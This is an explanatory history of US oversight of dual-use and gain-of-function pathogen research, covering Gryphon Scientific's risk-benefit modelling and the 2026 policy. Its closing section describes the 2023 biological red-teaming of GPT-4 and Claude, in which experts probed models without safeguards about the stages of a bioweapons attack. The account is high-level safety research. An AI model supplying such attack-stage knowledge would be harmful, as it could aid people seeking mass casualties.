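Fouchier's experiment came before both policies, but it shows how the test works. It meets the first condition because highly pathogenic bird flu is on the list, and the second because the team wanted to know whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. The third condition takes more judgment, because the committee must decide whether someone could directly misuse the results. NSABB's members had split 12 to 6 on a very similar question. If the committee decided that the project was DURC, the likely outcome would be a plan covering containment, security and publication. The U.S. government's *Companion Guide* to the two policies anticipated that most DURC would still go ahead.

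Kawaoka's experiment is less straightforward because his virus was a hybrid of part of H5N1 and a different flu strain, and the guide excluded work that used only genes from a listed agent. A committee would first have had to decide whether the hybrid counted as bird flu. If it did not, the policy would not have covered a project that NSABB had once wanted to keep partly secret.

### A yes-or-no test that relies on researchers

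In a DURC review, the committee assigns research to a category without estimating how likely misuse is or how many people it might harm. The guide says that assessing the risks "requires speculation" about how someone might misuse the information. The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, by contrast, was built on probabilities. There is a good case for the simpler approach, since five people at a university have no intelligence about terrorists, and even the Department of Homeland Security's figures had turned out to be less precise than they looked. But a category cannot show which of two DURC projects is more dangerous, or how much a mitigation plan has reduced the danger.

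The review also begins with the researcher, as Fink's committee had proposed. In the government's first draft, researchers only had to report that they were using a listed agent. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains why the final version also asked them to assess the seven effects. Nine of the 14 comments on this point supported the added assessment, and two institutions that already worked this way reported stronger reviews and better compliance. Four opposed it, arguing that the judgment was subjective and that researchers lacked the expertise to make it.

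Researchers know their own experiments best, but they are not the only check. Laboratories must register select agents, so an institution should know who has them, and federal agencies read proposals and progress reports. This oversight is weakest when an experiment produces a dangerous effect that nobody expected, because the researcher will be the first to know and may be the only one for some time.

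### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious objection to the short agent list was that it left out every other pathogen, weakened forms of the listed ones and experiments done entirely on a computer. One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects, which would have been closer to the Fink report. The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that this kind of oversight was new to many institutions, and promised to consider a wider scope once they had experience of it. Of the 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 favoured the proposed list or a shorter one. Most of the responses to the draft came from research institutions, which would have had to do the extra work, so that majority is not strong evidence that the list was adequate.

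Critics also objected that the rules depended on federal funding. This was true of institutions, but less so of individual projects. If a university received any federal funding for life sciences, the 2014 policy covered all its work with the 15 agents, including work that a private donor paid for. A company with no such funding was exempt, though the government "strongly encouraged" it to set up its own review. In its 2016 draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, the NSABB working group found that existing policies did not cover all the gain-of-function research that raised concern, and urged the government to consider oversight regardless of who paid.

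Researchers had mixed incentives, at best, to report. A researcher whose project turned out to be DURC could wait up to 150 days after the committee's decision for an approved plan, while one who said nothing faced no delay and risked a penalty only if someone noticed. That penalty could extend to the institution's federal funding for other life-science research, but each agency decided for itself how to ensure compliance. The government responded by appealing to a "culture of responsibility", requiring training, and insisting that the DURC label was not a mark against a project. It also dropped the idea of reviewing proposals before they had won funding, after eight commenters pointed out that most of that effort would be wasted.

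These changes made the policy easier for honest researchers to follow, but they did little to catch anyone who failed to report. On 17 October 2014, less than a month after releasing the policy and almost a year before it took effect, the government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments.

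## The gain-of-function funding pause and Gryphon's risk-benefit analysis

The pause withheld new federal money from experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) says the White House planned to lift the pause once it had a new policy. NSABB would advise on that policy, and Gryphon would assess the risks and benefits under a contract with NIH.

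The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 dealt with deliberate misuse, but much of the argument about gain-of-function work was about accidents. By early 2015, scientists on opposite sides had published estimates of the chance of an accidental pandemic, and these estimates differed by a factor of several million.

### Rival estimates of an accidental pandemic

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had opposed these experiments before the pause. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. They read the code as allowing an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and cannot be obtained by safer means. By this standard, flu researchers had to show both that their work was useful and that safer experiments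 could not provide the same benefits.

Lipsitch then estimated the risk with Thomas Inglesby, a co-author of the 2002 paper on Dark Winter, using accident records from laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment. According to a summary quoted in the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, they estimated that each year of research in one such laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, and that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The summary gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, although multiplying the two lower bounds gives 200.

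Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had been at the centre of the 2011 dispute, responded in 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident data but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated the chance of an infection at below one in 10 million per worker per year. He also assumed that any infected worker would have been vaccinated against a matching virus, would be taking antiviral drugs and would go into quarantine. On these assumptions, he expected a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

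Both estimates have the same structure:

**Chance of a pandemic = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection spreads out of control**

Klotz (2015), in a letter about Fouchier's calculation, supplies the infection rate on each side, and the chance of uncontrolled spread follows by division.

| Per laboratory, per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
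| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5 to 50 percent | about 1 in 33,000 |
| Chance of a pandemic | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 1 in 33 billion |

The infection rates differ by a factor of 2,000, and the chances of uncontrolled spread differ by a factor of roughly 1,700 to 17,000. If the two sides agreed on only one of these figures, their overall estimates would still differ by a factor of thousands.

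Lipsitch and Inglesby had the better evidence on the infection rate. Many people with access to a BSL-3 laboratory spend little time inside it, so a rate per person can make the work look safer than it is. In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) preferred a rate per hour of work. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1 percent risk for each 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. With so few infections, chance alone leaves a range of about 0.2 to 2.8 percent, but even 0.2 percent is some 20,000 times Fouchier's figure.

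Fouchier pointed out that laboratories had gone decades without a confirmed influenza infection or release. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot support an estimate as low as his. If laboratories complete a combined 1,000 years of work without an infection, statisticians can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent a year. His lower figure therefore depends on assumptions about the precautions. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection, and a worker who mistakes it for a cold or hides it may also have stopped taking the drugs. When safeguards can fail together, multiplying their separate failure rates makes an accident look much less likely than it is.

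The high estimate is also weak, because Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection rates from BSL-3 laboratories in general, and Fouchier's laboratory had additional protections that must have reduced the risk somewhat. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that virology laboratories were safer than others, but nobody had measured the difference.

Klotz also asked what happens when many laboratories do the same work. If each has the same chance *p* of an escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape among *n* laboratories over *y* years is:

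**1 − (1 − p)^(n × y)**

At the 1-in-500 infection rate, one laboratory has a 2 percent chance of an escape in ten years. Thirty laboratories, twice the number that NIH was funding to study such pathogens, together have a 45 percent chance. Using the rate from Fouchier's analysis lowers that figure to 0.03 percent. Klotz did not consider even that risk negligible. Using an example in which a pandemic kills 140 million people, he calculated an expected toll of 4,200 deaths for the whole research enterprise. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, saw no valid argument in Klotz's analysis for restricting a specific line of virus research.

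The historical record was also disputed. Fouchier said in 2014 that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. CIDRAP's commentary *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) replied that this was hard to reconcile with evidence about an H1N1 flu strain in an article that Kawaoka himself had co-written. Smaller accidents have clearly occurred, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented human exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

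### How Gryphon modelled an accident

Gryphon's risk-benefit analysis (RBA) took eight months, and Casagrande led it. He presented the results to NSABB on 7 January 2016. As Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the study was comparative throughout. It asked how much risk a modified virus added to research on the wild type, meaning a strain as it occurs in nature, and how much benefit the experiment added to what scientists could learn by other means. One reason for this baseline was practical. Many of the alternatives to gain-of-function work use wild-type viruses, so a ban would not remove all the risk. (The later chatbot studies had a similar reason for comparing AI with the internet.)

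For accidents, Gryphon multiplied three quantities:

**Risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak**

Each needed its own model, and for infections the team used fault trees. A fault tree, unlike the event tree in the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, starts from the accident and works backward through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. In an invented example, contaminated air leaves a laboratory only if an exhaust fan fails and someone responds wrongly to the alarm. If the fan fails on one day in 3,000 and people mishandle one alarm in 100, both happen on one day in 300,000. The analysts repeat this calculation for spills, needlesticks, animal bites and every other route they can think of, then add up the results.

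The local outbreak came from a branching process, which follows an infection from person to person. Each case infects a random number of others, and the chain either dies out or grows. Two parameters matter here. One is R₀, the average number of people a case infects when nobody is immune. The other is *k*, which describes how evenly cases share the spreading. When *k* is low, a few people infect many others and most infect nobody. In a standard version of the model:

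**Chance that a case infects nobody = (1 + R₀/k)^(−k)**

If R₀ is 2 and *k* is 10, the chance that an infected person infects no one else is 16 percent. If *k* is 0.1, the chance is 74 percent, even though the average number of new infections is the same. Gryphon found that coronaviruses resemble the low-*k* example, so most infections in the community lead to no further case, even when the infected laboratory worker mixes freely with other people, whereas most influenza cases in the community lead to at least one more.

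For outbreaks that escaped local control, Gryphon used an SEIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered and calculates how many move between the groups each day. The team nested several of these models to track the virus's spread between countries.

Few of the inputs were known exactly, so the team gave many of them a range of plausible values and used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of results. Where the literature gave no figure, Gryphon interviewed people who worked in laboratories, biosafety or public health. It asked researchers, for example, how often they ran certain experiments or how many animals they infected. Only the researchers knew some of these details, but they also had an interest in the outcome, and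 Gryphon had no independent records to check their answers against.

### What made a modified virus more dangerous

The fault trees produced the following comparison of laboratory infections, with work on seasonal influenza set at 1. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulations.

| Virus | Containment | Relative probability of an infection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | BSL-2 | 1 | set by definition |
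| Avian influenza | BSL-3 | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
| Pandemic influenza | BSL-3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| SARS coronavirus | BSL-3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS coronavirus | BSL-3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

Gryphon counted infections of wild birds as well as people, and most of the avian figure of 0.43 comes from birds. The figures in the table also depend on the conditions in which scientists handle each virus. Seasonal influenza ranks high partly because scientists handle it at BSL-2, which provides less protection than BSL-3. Casagrande concluded that moving modified seasonal strains to BSL-3 might offset the added risk, mostly because workers there have extra respiratory protection.

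Modifying a virus hardly changed the chance of infecting a laboratory worker. The only trait that raised it significantly was the ability to grow faster in culture than any wild virus, and Casagrande doubted that scientists had much reason to want that. Modifications mainly affected what happened after an infection. Increased transmissibility mattered most for avian influenza and the coronaviruses, because the wild strains spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic easily. For the strains behind past influenza pandemics, which already spread well, the only modification that added significant risk was resistance to antiviral drugs, and only in rich countries with large stocks of the drugs.

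These findings are more useful than a general verdict on gain-of-function research, because the same modification can be important in one virus and nearly irrelevant in another. Gryphon found that adapting avian influenza to mammals reduced the chance of an outbreak if nothing else about the virus changed. But Casagrande warned that many such traits were linked, so in practice one may not change without another. He also warned that nobody could translate an increase in transmission between caged ferrets into a specific R₀ for people in a city. The models could therefore show what would happen if a virus had a given R₀, but not whether a particular experiment would produce a virus with that R₀.

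### The dispute over the 1918 comparator

Gryphon used the 1918 pandemic virus as its upper reference point. A modified influenza strain would exceed the pandemic risk of every known wild strain only if it spread as well as a pandemic virus and also killed at least 5 percent of those infected. Every other combination of traits and the more transmissible coronaviruses carried less total risk than the 1918 strain, or at most the same.

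One argument for this yardstick is that laboratories already worked with the 1918 virus, so it indicated a level of risk that the government had accepted. Another is that it is a real pathogen with a known history, unlike the hypothetical viruses in the models.

But using the 1918 virus as the benchmark makes most gain-of-function work look mild, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The virus had disappeared from circulation, and laboratories could study it only because scientists had re-created it. Such re-creation is among the most contested kinds of experiment, and someone who objects to it will not accept the virus as a measure of tolerable risk. Work that poses less risk than the 1918 virus could also still cause an enormous disaster. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), a later attempt to estimate the value of preventing pandemics, uses the RBA's figure of 4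 million to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of wild-type influenza.

The result also depends on the baseline. Making bird flu more transmissible adds a great deal of risk compared with studying ordinary bird flu, as Gryphon's own models showed, but it may add none compared with studying the 1918 virus. The wild strain that researchers would otherwise use is surely the better baseline for deciding whether to fund an experiment. The 1918 comparison instead indicates how bad the worst laboratory accident could be.

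### Why relative figures could not settle the argument

NIH had asked for a measurement of absolute risk, and Gryphon could not provide one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, blamed missing data. The relative figures in the table hold whether laboratories working on seasonal influenza have one infection a year or one every thousand years. If Gryphon had underestimated every human error by a factor of five, most of that mistake would cancel out of the ratios but not out of a forecast, so the ratios were safer to publish. The ratios also leave out the number of laboratories doing the work, which had made a large difference in Klotz's calculation.

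The largest gap concerned human error, which Gryphon identified as the main component of laboratory risk. In its models, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan alarm than the fan was to fail. A mistake after an exposure could also greatly increase the risk of spread, since a worker who reports the exposure at once and isolates is far less likely to infect anyone. Yet Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of error rates measured in biological settings, a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

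The United States also had no complete record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and the government did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating. Ritterson and Casagrande contrasted this with aviation. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after a United Airlines flight narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but word had not reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, and accident rates later fell to about a third of their early-1970s level. Aircraft and training improved over the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to the reporting system alone. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and accident tracking, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget.

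They conceded that the lack of absolute numbers had distracted from the policy debate, because nobody could say how much risk was acceptable. Others read absolute numbers into the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites the risk-benefit analysis for a 0.002 to 0.1 percent annual chance of a global pandemic from an accident in US research of this kind. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, and it equals what Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated for one laboratory, although it covers the entire country.

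### Theft, sabotage and a break-even rate

Deliberate acts were even harder to quantify. Gryphon reviewed past incidents and the security of high-containment laboratories to identify plausible acts by insiders and outsiders, such as bombings, thefts and sabotage. It then matched each act to an accident with similar results and reused the accident models. Casagrande called this part "semi-quantitative" because the models could estimate the consequences of a theft but not how often someone would attempt one.

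Instead of guessing that frequency, the team calculated how high it would have to be to matter:

**Rate of covert infections × chance that each starts an outbreak = rate of accidental infections × chance that each starts an outbreak**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratory accidents infect one worker a year and 1 in 100 of those infections starts an outbreak. Suppose also that secretly infecting a member of the public starts an outbreak half the time. One such act every 50 years would then create as much risk as all the accidents. Infected workers are less likely to start an outbreak because laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate them after an exposure, while nobody would be monitoring a member of the public who did not know they were infected.

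Using its own estimates, Gryphon found that one covert infection of the public every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as accidents. Casagrande thought that thefts and similar acts had been frequent enough to justify giving biosecurity as much attention as biosafety.

The approach was sensible because a reader can judge whether "once a century" sounds plausible without trusting a made-up probability, but it produces a threshold rather than a forecast. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* read the RBA as concluding that misuse was about as serious as accidents, and doubled its estimate of the pandemic risk to account for misuse. The doubling is defensible only if covert infections happen at about the break-even rate. The paper then assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States and multiplied by four, which gave a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 percent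 a year.

### When published information still carries a risk

An attacker may not need to steal anything if the method is in a journal. Gryphon assessed this danger separately, trait by trait:

1. Would the modified virus be more useful to an attacker than the wild type? If so, the result has "dual utility".
2. Has anyone already published a method for producing the trait, and how simple is it?
3. Which actors have the ability and the motive to use the information?

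In Gryphon's analysis, information risk remained only if a result had dual utility and was not yet public. If a method was already in print, Gryphon treated the risk as "already realized" and assumed that another paper on the subject would not add to it.

By this test, little risk remained for influenza, because scientists had published methods for all the relevant traits, although some methods were incomplete or required skill in molecular biology. Significant risk remained for the coronaviruses, on which less had been published, but a lack of suitable laboratory models held back the research.

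The test rightly focuses on what a new paper would add, as some of the experts at WHO's 2012 meeting on the H5N1 papers had done. But it assumes that once a method has been published, later papers add no risk. A later paper can simplify the method, correct its mistakes or explain a step that the first team left out, and a review can gather scattered results in one place. The test also omits what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since an attacker may learn which old method to use from a paper that contains no new one.

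Gryphon recorded how simple the published methods were, so its analysts clearly knew that having access to a method is not the same as being able to use it. But its final rating for influenza was "minimal", even though it noted in its own table that some methods required trained people. Critics of threat assessments, such as Ouagrham-Gormley, would say that the remaining protection comes from would-be attackers lacking that skill. If so, a source that supplied some of the skill could increase the risk without revealing anything unpublished, and Gryphon's test would not detect the increase.

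### Benefits without a common scale

To assess the benefits, the team collected every argument for or against gain-of-function research that it could find in the literature, contacted the authors and tried to confirm or refute each claim. It also interviewed specialists in vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. The team mainly asked whether another approach could deliver the same benefit, the same test that Lipsitch and Galvani had drawn from the Nuremberg Code.

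Gryphon found that the benefits of gain-of-function experiments varied by purpose. Experiments that make influenza viruses grow better were the only way to improve vaccine production in the near term. Testing whether viruses can develop resistance to a new drug was critical for getting the drug approved. Researchers needed to alter which animals coronaviruses infect to create animals that develop a human-like disease. Other benefits depended less on gain-of-function experiments. Work on transmissibility helped officials judge which animal flu viruses might cause a pandemic, especially when a virus had just emerged, but other kinds of data contributed more.

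This last finding partly supported each side of the H5N1 dispute. Gryphon agreed with supporters that the ferret experiments helped, but did not find them indispensable. Since transmissibility was also the trait that added most to the risk of avian influenza, the most dangerous research had a weaker claim to being irreplaceable than some less dangerous work.

In the RBA, Gryphon expressed risks as ratios and benefits as judgments such as "critical" or "helpful", with no estimate of lives saved, so it could not subtract one from the other. NSABB and the government still had to decide how much risk a somewhat better surveillance system was worth.

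### From the pause to the 2024 policy

NSABB made its final recommendations in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed additional oversight, namely work expected to produce a pathogen that was highly virulent, highly transmissible and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. Gryphon had singled out a similar combination of traits for influenza, and the board had Gryphon's results when it deliberated. Gryphon's influence on another recommendation is better documented. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that NSABB recommended a database of accidents and near misses partly because they had urged it.

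The White House issued guidance on reviewing such research in January 2017 but left out the database. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework that December, and NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted more than three years. Under the framework, a panel of officials examined proposals to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before HHS decided whether to fund them. The 2014 DURC policy also remained in force, so an institution might have to apply both sets of rules to the same experiment.

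The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan revived the argument. In May 2024 the White House released a policy that combined the two systems. DURC became Category 1, which covered more pathogens than the old list of 15, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential became Category 2, with stricter review. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted that more studies would need special review but that the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

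Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. NIH published its instructions in January 2025. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where the rules barred federal funding for either category.

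### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. According to its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH began to act on the order within two days. In June it told researchers that it would terminate or suspend affected projects. The University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces NIH's definition, which covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or transmissible. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch, who supported tighter rules, cautiously backed the order, while other scientists complained that its vague wording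 could stop useful, low-risk studies.

On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It keeps the seven effects from the DURC policies, with small wording changes, but applies them to any biological agent instead of a list of agents. Under the 2014 policy, any one of these effects triggered a review. Now the government will not fund research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of them, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy also explicitly bans the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

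Research that could merely "potentially" produce such an effect may still go ahead, after the following steps:

1. The lead researcher judges whether the proposal falls under the policy and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan to ensure that no banned research takes place.
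4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

As under the 2014 rules, the process starts with the researcher's own judgment, but the new policy does more to check it. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a researcher whose work unexpectedly falls under the policy must stop and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher doesn't, both the researcher and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty is a stronger incentive to report than the old policy offered, but it may also lead cautious scientists to avoid whole areas of research.

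The government defends the policy in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) by saying that it replaces several complicated and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch disagreed that it was clear, telling *Science* that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the money should go into safe facilities and training.

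The RBA supports Lipsitch's complaint. The ban depends on a "substantial risk" of producing a trait and on "significant negative societal consequences", but the policy sets no numerical level for either. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of new medicines and vaccines against the harm, which is the calculation that Gryphon's team could not complete in eight months. The list of seven effects is also less precise than Gryphon's findings. It treats a change in the animals a virus can infect much like an increase in transmissibility, though Gryphon found that the two have very different consequences for avian influenza. Reviewers could correct for this when they consider the harm to society, if they have the models and the time.

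Work done entirely on a computer remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the computer-designed organism. This follows the RBA's reasoning, which treated computational studies as an information risk with no risk of infection. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this choice with a funding ban.

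The accident data that Ritterson and Casagrande wanted may improve a little. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would require the institutions it supports to report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures. It took comments until 19 October. NIH already requires reports of serious accidents in genetic engineering research, and the draft would extend the rules to cover research on unmodified pathogens. To calculate an accident rate, NIH would also need to know how many hours people spend in these laboratories.

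The new gain-of-function rules were not fully in operation in early December 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) commits it to the earlier date, but NIH does not appear to have met it. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until its guidance is out and the national review body exists. There are 40 of these projects, according to a Chinese article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

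## The first biological tests of chatbots, 2023

Gryphon Scientific began testing chatbots in February 2023, seven years after it presented its gain-of-function analysis to NSABB. ChatGPT had been public for about three months, and Anthropic wanted specialists to find out what its Claude models could tell someone planning a biological attack. By the end of the year, OpenAI and a group around the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt had also published tests, and the Claude findings had reached the White House and the Senate.

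### OpenAI's expert testers

OpenAI published the first of these tests in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in March 2023. According to the card, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it the same month. More than 50 took part, but their fields ranged from law to healthcare, and only some examined weapons risks. Those who did covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together, so few findings are specific to biology.

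The weapons testers chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and search engines. GPT-4 cut the time they needed, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But OpenAI did not report the number of questions or testers, the average time saved, or whether the tools were assigned at random. If the same person researched a question twice, the second attempt would have been quicker with any tool. The testers may also have chosen questions that suit a chatbot. The result was a good reason to run a proper experiment, but it did not provide enough evidence to estimate uplift.

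In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...*, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had tested the model for about ten hours, mostly using a version that lacked safety training. Kahn had looked for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google, and she found its detailed, step-by-step answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming. Her tests concerned disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so her opinion carries less weight on biology.

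OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, because it could quickly find obscure public information and explain it simply. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But the testers also found that its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers contained more errors. These errors could most easily mislead people without training, who are the least able to notice them.

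### Gryphon's questions for Claude

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes Anthropic's project with biosecurity experts. The work took more than 150 hours over six months, or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. The experts used a private version of Claude without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to the public one. They and Anthropic's staff first worked out what kinds of information would be dangerous, how an attacker would combine them, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be to cause harm.

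Gryphon asked several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. Biodefense analysts had long divided attacks into such stages, and the event tree in the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had 17. But Gryphon tested whether a model could supply the knowledge for each stage, and Casagrande gave no probability that an attacker would complete any of them.

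Gryphon repeated every question because an LLM's answers vary, and the number of repeats limits what the scores can show. If a model answers correctly a fraction *p* of the time and the testers ask *n* times, the share of correct answers they observe will usually fall within this distance of *p*:

**Margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

If the model gets a question right half the time, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points with ten attempts and 1 point with 10,000. Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it nearly always gets wrong, but not to reliably detect a modest improvement.

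To look for a trend, Gryphon tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, with the developers' help. It used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. People could hardly have marked so many answers by hand, and Casagrande did not explain how the team graded them. The repetition made the scores precise for those questions, but the test did not measure whether the models had improved equally on others.

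The current models answered almost every question in the full set correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always, but they also made frequent mistakes and invented facts. Being right at least sometimes is a low standard for a project that needs many correct answers. If an attacker needs ten correct answers and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, the figure rises to 60 percent. An expert who could spot the errors would do better than this, but a fairly small gain in reliability could make a large difference for a novice.

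Casagrande thought that the models could help trained scientists with the parts of an attack that their training had not covered, and could help people with less training with the biology itself. One of his colleagues, who had been a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that studied a pandemic-capable virus, judged that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level. This judgment bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge, but it is one specialist's opinion of written advice. A novice would also have to notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the correction.

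Anthropic's own summary was more guarded, reporting that Claude often produced expert-level answers in some areas but not in most. Anthropic thought that an LLM without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, and that this effect was "likely small today" but growing. This estimate was an informed guess, since Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. In response to the findings, the company changed how it trained Claude and added filters to block harmful answers.

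Based on this trend, Casagrande wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk low a year earlier, because the models did not understand scientific concepts then, and that models that could truly help an attacker might exist within another year. The test of earlier versions supports the first claim well, but the second assumes that improvement on a dozen or so questions would continue and would carry over to a complete project.

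In a second project for Anthropic, Gryphon looked beyond weapons and held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which kinds of misuse were most dangerous and what missing knowledge prevented them. The resulting list included damage to ecosystems, disruption of the biotechnology industry, attacks on laboratories, and the use of an LLM to reconstruct details redacted from a sensitive scientific document. At WHO's 2012 meeting on the bird flu papers, some participants had said that a knowledgeable scientist could reconstruct such details unaided, so a capable chatbot would further weaken the case for redaction. Anthropic wanted the list to train its models not to help with these scenarios.

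### Two exercises from an MIT group

Esvelt's group tested chatbots with students and volunteers. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a class at MIT. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate-level scientific training, had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions, use several other chatbots, and consult search engines on their own devices. Each group then reported its findings, which formed the basis of the paper.

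All three groups got the chatbots to name viruses that specialists already considered threats and to point to published laboratory methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a pandemic agent, LLMs would make it "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. That conclusion goes well beyond what an hour of questions can support. Nobody tested whether the students could carry out any of the methods, and Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert reliably through the process. They blamed this mostly on a lack of public knowledge about suitable viruses, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley would have expected the laboratory work to be an obstacle as well.

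Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their study was a qualitative classroom exercise, without detailed records or a preregistered plan. The students had earlier heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which may have prompted some of their questions. They could also use search engines throughout, so the reports do not show which discoveries depended on a chatbot.

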